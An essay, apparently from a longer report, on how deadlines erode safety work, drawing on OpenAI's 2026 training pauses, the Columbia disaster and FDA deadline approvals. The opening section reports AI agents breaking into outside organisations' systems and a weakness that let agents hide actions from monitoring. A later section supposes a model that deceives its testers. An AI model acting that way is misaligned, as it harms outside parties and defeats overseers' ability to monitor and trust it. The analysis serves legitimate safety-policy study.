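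OpenAI decided for itself when to end both pauses. In October METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders therefore know that training stopped and restarted, but have to rely largely on OpenAI's judgment that it was safe to continue.

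### Why OpenAI could wait

OpenAI was willing to stop in 2026 even though it faced many of the same competitors as in 2025. The most obvious difference was a public failure. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, and it eventually told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. A second break-in could have brought lawsuits and regulation, whereas a missed biology test may never have any visible consequence, and the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company.

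OpenAI's 2025 framework also says that if a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI still had to decide when a model had reached that level, and it paused some training before settling on a rating for Astra. But staff who want to stop a training run are in a stronger position if the company has already promised to do so.

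The pauses were also less costly to OpenAI's business than they sound, because they were short and covered only part of its work. During the September pause the company released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. It advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price, which must have reduced the commercial loss from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Limited releases are another way to reduce the commercial losses from caution. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

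Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training that August. There is no sign that the two companies coordinated, but each would have had less to fear from a short delay because its rival was slowing down too.

OpenAI still had its chips when each pause ended, which is the most important point for the claim about cutoffs. It lost about two weeks the first time and 11 days the second. A developer expecting a cutoff would have to make up the time later. In the worked model above, where 100 rounds stand for 18 months and the cutoff comes after round 90, a two-week pause would use up about 2.6 rounds. If the developer still tried to meet the date, its setback risk would rise from 13 to 17 percent. The pause would be worthwhile only if it made the work safer by at least that much.

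OpenAI's record therefore supports only part of the claim. It suggests that a developer in a hurry may shorten its tests, though the evidence comes mainly from anonymous sources and a few outside testers. It also shows that a developer under pressure from rivals can stop when the danger is obvious and it can tolerate the delay. A threatened cutoff could make a delay much harder to tolerate, but OpenAI never had to decide whether to delay under such a threat.

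### Setting a minimum

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most of the severe risks it covers and most test methods. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. According to NPR, the EU's AI Act only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators.

The US approach is voluntary. An order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to R&D World, the figure had come down from 90 days. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer three days and still meet the request. The order covers models selected by a classified test of hacking ability, so it could miss one that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking.

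A minimum testing period would not guarantee adequate testing, because the developer could provide an unfinished model, refuse to remove its safeguards or change it after the tests. A rule would also have to cover access and define how large a change restarts the period. At today's pace of releases, developers would have a reason to describe new models as minor updates.

A rule that applies only when a company is about to release a model publicly comes too late for some dangers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that while a model is still inside the company, staff can misuse it, thieves can steal it and the model itself can cause harm. The models that hacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so a longer wait before release would not have prevented the attack.

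Delaying a model's public release may even make matters worse. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, published in July 2026, argues against it unless development and internal use are delayed too. A developer that can't sell a model can still use it to build the next one, and outsiders will know less about what it can do. By that July, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the public for four months.

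The alternative is to make developers wait before their own staff can use a model widely. OpenAI has introduced something like this. It required Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use, then restricted it for an initial period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. The system card doesn't give the length of that period, and OpenAI can change the arrangement at any time. This kind of wait would also be harder to enforce than one before public release, because outsiders can see when a model goes on sale but not when employees start using it.

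Outside assessors working inside the company could make this easier to check. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first organisations in such a programme. Assessors who are there while a model is in training don't have to fit all their work into the last week before release, though they still depend on OpenAI for access.

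A minimum testing period would stop a developer from shortening the required tests, but the developer could still rush its other work. Suppose that in the worked model, a developer whose supply ends after round 80 must set aside the last five rounds, or roughly four weeks, for testing. It then has to finish the rest of its work by round 75, which raises its setback risk from 30 to 40 percent. The tests might catch some of the resulting problems, but the developer would have no time left to fix them before the cutoff.

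## The space shuttle Columbia and the February 2004 deadline

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing its crew of seven. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam had come off the shuttle's fuel tank shortly after launch and broken the heat shield on the left wing. During re-entry, hot air entered the wing and melted its structure.

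At the time, NASA was trying to launch a part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004 and risked losing political support for the station's growth if it failed. This resembles a threatened cutoff, because NASA's work depended on money that others could withhold. The case also shows how an organisation can behave under a deadline when it is not racing a rival.

### Why NASA treated the date as fixed

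*Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, traces the February 2004 deadline to the space station's budget. By January 2001 the station was $4 billion over its projected cost. The Bush administration limited it to a smaller version called "core complete", with room for three astronauts. The last American piece of this version was Node 2, a module to which Europe and Japan would attach their laboratories.

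That November a task force proposed a two-year trial period for NASA, with the government assessing in autumn 2003 how well the agency was running the station programme. The station could grow if NASA had done well, but would otherwise stay at core complete. Sean O'Keefe, then deputy director of the White House budget office, adopted the idea, and a week later President Bush nominated him to run NASA.

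NASA's shuttle office had worked out the date of 19 February 2004 from another of the task force's proposals, a limit of four shuttle flights a year. Neither O'Keefe nor the task force's chairman named the date in the testimony that the Board quoted. The date was realistic at first, and managers assumed they could postpone it if necessary. But NASA's new leaders came to see an on-time launch as proof that their approach was working. Programme managers briefed O'Keefe every month, and typically more than half of their slides were about how many days they had to spare. NASA headquarters also sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date.

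NASA stood to lose the station's expansion, not its existing programmes, but some employees were unsure how serious the threat was. One told the Board they didn't know whether missing the date would mean "the end of NASA".

The threat was conditional, like the threats of sabotage discussed earlier, but it rewarded NASA for finishing on time and not for slowing down.

### How NASA used up its spare time

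By late summer 2002, NASA had to launch ten flights in less than 16 months to meet the February 2004 deadline. Technical problems had grounded all the shuttles that summer. In September, managers postponed several earlier launches but not Node 2, which left four launches for the last five months. That was a slightly faster rate than in 1985, the year before NASA lost Challenger.

Columbia had never flown to the station. Managers decided to convert it for station flights as soon as it returned from a research mission in January 2003, so a delay to that mission could now delay Node 2.

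NASA gained time by planning work over holidays and hiring a third shift, but it also reduced some checks. Charts that managers showed O'Keefe in December 2002 listed reduced requirements for inspecting the shuttles' structure and less testing of Node 2. The module's Italian builder had already delayed delivery three times, by six months in total. Seven flight controllers also worked on Columbia's last mission without current certification. The Board thought managers had either accepted this because of the schedule or been too busy to notice. None of these shortcuts involved the foam, but they are the most direct evidence that NASA saved time on safety work.

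The December charts also showed a most likely launch date for Node 2 between 19 March and 19 April 2004, one to two months after the 19 February target. NASA kept the target anyway. In the worked models above, a developer that isn't sure how much work is left may keep hurrying after success becomes unlikely, and NASA seems to have done the same.

### The foam loss of October 2002

NASA originally required that the fuel tank not shed debris, yet it lost foam on most flights. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam near one of the points where the shuttle attached to the tank. Foam had come off this ramp on about one in ten of the flights for which NASA had good enough pictures.

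On 7 October 2002, a 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece came off the ramp and hit one of the booster rockets launching the shuttle Atlantis. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an "In-Flight Anomaly". Under NASA's rules, engineers would then have had to solve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch.

The shuttle programme's managers, led by Ron Dittemore, decided against this. NASA had never before noticed foam missing from this ramp without calling it an anomaly. The managers instead assigned the team responsible for the tank an "action" to find the cause and propose a solution by 5 December, although the next launch was planned for 10 November. They later postponed the due date until after Columbia's return.

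The Board thought the February date for Node 2 had probably influenced this decision, but NASA also had a more immediate deadline. The November flight was due to collect a crew from the station, and if it slipped beyond early December, the crew would exceed the 180-day limit on their stay. Managers might therefore have made the same decision without the February date.

On 31 October, NASA managers met to review whether the November flight was safe, and they accepted weak arguments that it was. The tank project's manager said that the ramp's design had not changed, which was wrong, and that experienced workers had applied the foam. He also argued that foam was no more likely to come off than on earlier flights, but foam had come off on some of those flights, so this did not show that the next one was safe.

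NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp would not lose foam on the next flight. The office left out several earlier losses and did not account for flights without pictures. The Board's count suggested about 90 percent. After NASA's top safety official questioned the reasoning, the reviewers agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". They then approved the launch without changing the tank.

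The documents from Columbia's safety review don't mention the October foam loss. NASA's rules required a discussion of unresolved anomalies, but not of unfinished actions. Managers had labeled the foam loss an action rather than an anomaly, which also removed it from the next flight's list of things to check.

### Columbia's last flight

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and the next day analysts saw on film that a large piece of debris had hit its left wing. None of the pictures showed whether the debris had damaged the wing, so the analysts asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit. Engineers assessing the damage made two more requests over the following days.

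On 22 January a NASA manager asked the military to start planning for such pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, had the request cancelled within 90 minutes. She had asked several colleagues, but not the engineers studying the damage, whether there was a "requirement" for pictures. According to notes from that day, she said NASA couldn't do anything even if it found damage. She was also concerned about the time needed to turn Columbia into position, which would interrupt its experiments.

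The engineers learned that managers would ask for pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". But they couldn't show that the damage was serious enough without the pictures. The Challenger investigation had criticised NASA for a similar reversal, in which a contractor had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

Without pictures, the engineers estimated the damage with an equation called Crater. Researchers had tested it on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, while the piece that hit Columbia measured about 1,200. For the tiles under the wing, Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this because the equation had overestimated the damage from small pieces and didn't account for the tiles' tougher lower layer. For the front edge of the wing, where the foam had hit, they relied on old tests with ice and on their own judgment. They concluded that the damage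 did not endanger the flight, but stressed how uncertain this was.

On 24 January another manager passed their conclusion on to Ham's team. He mentioned the uncertainty, but nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes leave out the discussion of the debris. The team met only five times during the 16-day mission, although the rules called for daily meetings.

The schedule mattered because Ham was also helping to manage the next launch, about a month away. On 21 January she told her team that little could be done about the debris during the flight. She was more interested in whether the October arguments for continuing to fly were sound. That day she wrote to Dittemore that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". If NASA rejected those arguments, it would have to postpone the next flight, which could delay Node 2.

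The Board concluded that the programme's concern about the foam was mostly about the schedule rather than the danger to Columbia. Ham seems to have believed that foam was too light to do serious harm, and an expert whom managers trusted had told them that it would cause only a repair job, so the Board's conclusion doesn't mean she knowingly risked the crew to meet a date. However, when she asked by email whether she could rule out dangerous damage from foam, one colleague answered "NO". He replied several hours after she had cancelled the request for pictures, and she still didn't get any.

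### How much was due to the deadline

Senior managers told the Board that there had been no undue pressure to meet the February 2004 deadline. Workers disagreed, and some had worried that the pressure might compromise safety. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Harold Gehman, the Board's chairman, as saying that managers had denied the pressure "to a person" and that workers had confirmed it just as unanimously.

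The Board sided with the workers, but both groups may have been sincere. NASA praised employees for finding spare days, and nobody wanted to be the one to say the date was impossible, so the managers who set the schedule may have heard few complaints.

In its formal findings, the Board wrote only that the importance of the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions, including those about the October foam loss. In the same chapter's conclusion, it was more confident that the deadline had influenced many decisions before Columbia's launch, but wrote only that the deadline "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the two foam strikes.

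The main competing explanation is that NASA had got used to losing foam. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually accept something that isn't supposed to happen because nothing terrible has come of it. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Board's report that compares Columbia with Challenger, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

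NASA's earlier responses to foam loss support this explanation.

| Foam loss | NASA's response |
|---|---|
| June 1983 | Classified it as an anomaly, repaired the shuttle and closed the case without fixing the cause |
| June 1992 | Classified it as an anomaly, then closed one of two cases two days before the next flight as an "accepted flight risk" |
| November 1997 | Classified it as an anomaly, but flew nine more missions while testing solutions |
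| October 2002 | Assigned an action, then flew two missions before it was due |

NASA had been flying with unresolved foam problems for about a decade when it chose the February 2004 deadline. The new label managers gave the foam loss in 2002 may have made little difference to the November launch. If they had classified the loss as an anomaly, they could still have called it an accepted risk and closed the case before the launch, as they had in 1992. But the tight schedule might explain why they stopped using the stricter label in 2002, which habit alone doesn't explain.

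The two explanations also overlap. The Board found that pressure to keep to the flight schedule had at times cut short work on the foam problem. Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate Challenger, had described how engineers working to a schedule relax their safety criteria so that flights can leave on time. Years of smaller deadlines may have led NASA to treat foam loss as normal before the February 2004 deadline existed. That deadline would then have made this view harder to question.

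A lack of money probably mattered too. The shuttle programme had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over the previous decade. One of the cameras that should have filmed the foam hitting Columbia was out of focus because of poor maintenance.

### What NASA had learned from Challenger

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a faulty seal in one of its boosters. Engineers had seen problems with the seals on earlier flights, but NASA and the booster's manufacturer had come to regard them as an acceptable risk. The commission that investigated the accident recommended that NASA fly only as often as its resources allowed and set up a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA set up the office, but its space centres kept their own safety staff, who reported to the centres' directors.

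NASA was more careful for a while. In December 1988, about two months after shuttle flights resumed, debris hit Atlantis during launch. Mission Control immediately asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Columbia had no arm on its last flight, in 2003, but managers declined to inspect the damage by other means. After the Columbia accident, the Board repeated the earlier advice that NASA match its flight schedule to its resources.

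### What applies to an AI developer

The most useful lesson for AI is that a deadline can weaken a safety check even if nobody cancels the check. An AI developer might complete every planned test but, after finding that a model sometimes deceives its testers, put off investigating until after release. The developer might also rely on a test outside the range where it is known to work, for instance by assuming a safeguard tested on a small model will hold for a much larger one.

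One remedy is to give safety decisions to people who aren't responsible for the schedule. Warwick reports that the Board recommended an independent engineering authority for NASA. In an AI company, a similar group could decide which test results must stop a release, though a company facing a supply cutoff might be tempted to overrule it.

The comparison is inexact because NASA couldn't replace Congress as its funder, while an AI developer may be able to find another investor or supplier. But NASA's funders could have forgiven a late launch. In December 2002 the task force whose proposals had led to the date warned of "significant risk" in the schedule, and NASA could have cited that warning to request a postponement. A developer facing a supply cutoff may have no chance to ask for more time, so the pressure could be stronger than it was at NASA.

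NASA's failure also set back its own schedule. Managers had expected Node 2 to be a month or two late, but in May 2004 the next shuttle flight was still planned for March or April 2005, more than two years after the accident, according to Universe Today's *Second Interim Return to Flight Report Released* (2004). An AI developer might never suffer such a setback for skipping a test, since the harm can go unnoticed.

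Outsiders could also learn more about the Columbia accident than about the 2026 break-in. The Board spent nearly seven months on the accident, with a staff of more than 120. It examined over 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 formal interviews and allowed many people to speak off the record. Without the emails and interviews, outsiders would have had little evidence to weigh against the managers' denials. METR and Redwood Research had six days inside OpenAI to investigate the break-in.

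Even such a thorough investigation can't measure how much a deadline raises the risk. The Board examined these decisions because the flight ended in disaster, but the November 2002 flight left under similar pressure and landed safely. Measuring the effect requires comparing many similar decisions, such as drug approvals, made at different distances from a deadline.

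## Drug approvals just before review deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs under deadlines and afterwards collects reports of harm from them, so researchers can compare hundreds of its decisions. Approvals clearly bunch just before the deadlines. Several studies link these last-minute approvals to more safety problems, but FDA economists dispute the link, which depends on a small number of drugs.

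### Fees in return for dates

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge drug companies fees, which helped it hire more staff. In return, the agency accepted target dates of 12 months for a standard drug and six for a "priority" drug, one that treats a disease with no satisfactory alternative or significantly improves on existing treatments. In 1997 Congress cut the standard period to 10 months, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

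The FDA promises to decide on 90 percent of applications by their deadlines. No law requires this, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes, but missing the target could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees. By 2008 those fees paid for about half of its spending on new drug reviews.

A review that finishes a day late counts against the target as much as one that finishes six months late. The agency has less reason to hurry once the deadline has passed, so one would expect a rush of approvals just before the deadline and fewer afterwards.

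Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 (*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, 2012). Among priority drugs still under review in their sixth month, those with a six-month deadline were approved at about 17 times the rate of those from before the deadlines. The rate was about twice as high in the fourth month and about one and a half times as high in the eighth. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth after Congress shortened the review period, which is good evidence that the deadline itself causes the bunching.

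### The 2008 study and its correction

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn of Harvard published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on whether these last-minute approvals were less safe. They compared drugs approved shortly before their deadlines with drugs approved at any other time. They counted safety withdrawals, new "black-box" warnings (prominent warnings on a drug's label) and forms of a drug, such as a particular tablet, that the company stopped selling.

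The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the agency's own records had also missed many. He published his data and a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected results for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near their deadlines, 15 percent later received a black-box warning or were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent.

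These percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 did not belong there, the rates would be 10 and 5 percent and the difference would no longer be statistically significant, so the whole result depends on a handful of warnings.

The two sides may also have disagreed about which approvals were near a deadline. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, said that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, but in Carpenter's corrected data only 28 percent were.

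### The 2012 follow-up

Carpenter and new co-authors studied the question again, using 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others. The table gives odds ratios, which are close to the ratio of the two groups' risks when events are rare. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

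| Later event | Odds ratio for approval near the deadline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Discontinued form of the drug | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The result for discontinued forms could easily be due to chance. The other two results are statistically significant, but their ranges are so wide that the size of each effect is very uncertain. Among drugs approved from 1996 on, those approved near the deadline also had about 70 percent more safety alerts.

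A rushed approval could be less safe because the FDA also has to settle the drug's label, usually at the end of the review. The label tells doctors the dose, the risks and who should not take the drug. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried that deadlines led them to rush the label and made it harder to consult outside advisers. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline seemed less likely to do so than other approved drugs, but this difference was significant in only one of two models.

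So the FDA could be right to approve a drug and still do harm by hurrying, if it approves too high a dose or leaves out a warning.

### Do difficult drugs simply take longer?

The main objection is that drugs approved just before the deadline may have been riskier to begin with. A drug with worrying trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline. It might cause more harm later even if the reviewers took all the time they wanted.

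The 2012 study deals with this by adjusting for the disease a drug treats, its priority status, how many drugs for that disease already existed, the company's experience and the year. In a second analysis, Carpenter and colleagues matched near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times. Priority status matters because FDA officials consider greater risk acceptable in drugs for more serious conditions, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. But these adjustments can't account for a reviewer's private doubts. For example, an ambiguous sign of liver damage in a trial might both slow the review and predict a later withdrawal.

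Still, for difficulty alone to explain the gap, difficult drugs would have to be far more common among those approved near the deadline. Suppose that difficult drugs have a 20 percent chance of a serious safety problem and easy ones 4 percent, regardless of when the FDA approves them. To produce the corrected rates of 15 and 5 percent, about 69 percent of the near-deadline drugs would have to be difficult, but only 6 percent of the others. Yet the others include drugs that missed their deadlines, which ought to be the most difficult.

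In the 2012 study, drugs were more likely to get a new black-box warning if many treatments for the same disease already existed. Reviewers should have found those drugs easier to judge, so unfamiliarity doesn't seem to be the explanation either.

### Later studies disagree

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 study after correcting what they considered clear errors in its data and adding variables they thought were missing. They found that the link between time constraints and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also challenged the 2008 study, so he was defending his own agency, much as Carpenter was defending his own findings. Warnings and withdrawals were also so rare that an analysis could miss a real effect.

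Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that priority drugs and drugs approved with a black-box warning were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Other easily quantified information from the review generally didn't predict these problems. They suggested that reviewers might be unable to foresee, and therefore avoid, them.

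If that is right, more time would not have helped, but the main objection to Carpenter's work would also be weaker, because reviewers who can't tell which drugs are dangerous have no reason to spend longer on them. Reviewers may be able to tell, though, since they read much material that is hard to turn into numbers.

A 2017 *JAMA* study supports the link. It followed 222 drugs, approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. According to Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, approval near a deadline was significantly associated with more safety problems. The safety problems in the study included 61 black-box warnings and 59 other FDA safety notices but only three withdrawals, so it provides little evidence about the largest effect in the 2012 table. It also covers some of the same years as the earlier work, so it isn't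 a wholly independent replication.

### December, month-ends and holidays

A deadline can cause a rush even without a law or penalty behind it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined 3,312 US drug applications approved between 1980 and 2016 and 4,871 approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15 percent of the US approvals and 21 percent of the others, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly. The FDA replied that it approves only 12 percent of entirely new drugs in December, according to Awesome Capital's blog post *End-of-year US drug approvals tied to more adverse events* (2020).

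Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month, before Thanksgiving in the US, and before Lunar New Year in the three Asian countries. The holiday increases occurred only where people celebrated the holiday.

Cohen and colleagues knew of no country that formally judges its drug regulators on their output for the calendar year. The FDA reports its approvals by a budget year that ends in September, so a formal quota should have produced a rush in September. The researchers think reviewers want to finish pending work before a natural break. They suggest that reviewers rush approvals rather than rejections because outsiders can count approvals immediately, while side effects may take years to appear.

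The researchers compared reports of adverse effects for drugs that treated the same disease and were approved in the same year. Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports in both the US and the EU. The EU estimate easily passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the US estimate narrowly misses it. Drugs approved late in the month had about 24 percent more reports in the US but only 8 percent more in the EU. Some press coverage, such as Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, reported a much larger increase.

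Drugs approved in December also had more reported adverse effects in years when regulators left more of their approvals until that month, as one would expect if a heavier workload led to more careless reviews.

Cohen and colleagues have better evidence than the earlier studies on whether drugs approved in December differed from others. December drugs were no more novel, chemically or in how they worked, and had not spent unusually long under review. The researchers also used US application dates to work out when each review was due to finish. Drugs due in December did not have more adverse effects than others. The extra reports were associated with the date the FDA actually approved a drug, so companies don't seem to have timed risky applications for a lenient month.

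The drugs may still differ in hidden ways, and adverse-effect reports are a rough measure. Doctors fail to report many cases, and a popular drug attracts more reports than an equally safe one that few people take. Adjusting for how widely Americans used each drug did not change the US results. The researchers had no safety data from Asia and didn't know when regulators rejected drugs.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that the December rush causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the US and EU. For the lower figure, they multiplied 77 December drugs by 1,200 reports each, took 20 percent of the result as the excess, and counted 7.6 percent of that as deaths. This assumes that the drugs caused all of those deaths and that more careful reviews would have prevented them, which the data can't show. They acknowledge that the estimate also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug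 sooner.

### Reviewers and developers

FDA reviewers judge another organisation's product, while an AI developer that tests its own model decides whether to delay its own revenue. The FDA depends on companies' fees, but it doesn't lose sales when it rejects a drug. If deadlines affect even outside reviewers, they might affect a developer more.

The FDA can also meet its deadline by rejecting a drug. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a rejection often just returns the work to the company, with much less risk to the agency's reputation. A developer about to lose its power supply can't send a model back for more work, because it would have no time left to do it.

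Drug deadlines also apply only to the last stage of development, the review. By the time a company applies for approval, it has typically tested the drug on people for five to ten years, and a rushed reviewer still has the results. A rushed AI developer might never run its safety tests, so rushing could do more harm than it did in the drug studies.

The user-fee law gave the FDA money as well as deadlines. The centre that reviews drugs grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and the extra staff may have made up for some of the time pressure. A supply cutoff, by contrast, would give an AI developer a deadline and take resources away.

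Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators re-examine drugs approved in a year-end rush, perhaps in early January, before companies can sell them. An AI developer could likewise finish a model before a cutoff and delay its release until staff had checked it again, but only if the developer still had enough compute after the cutoff to run the tests.
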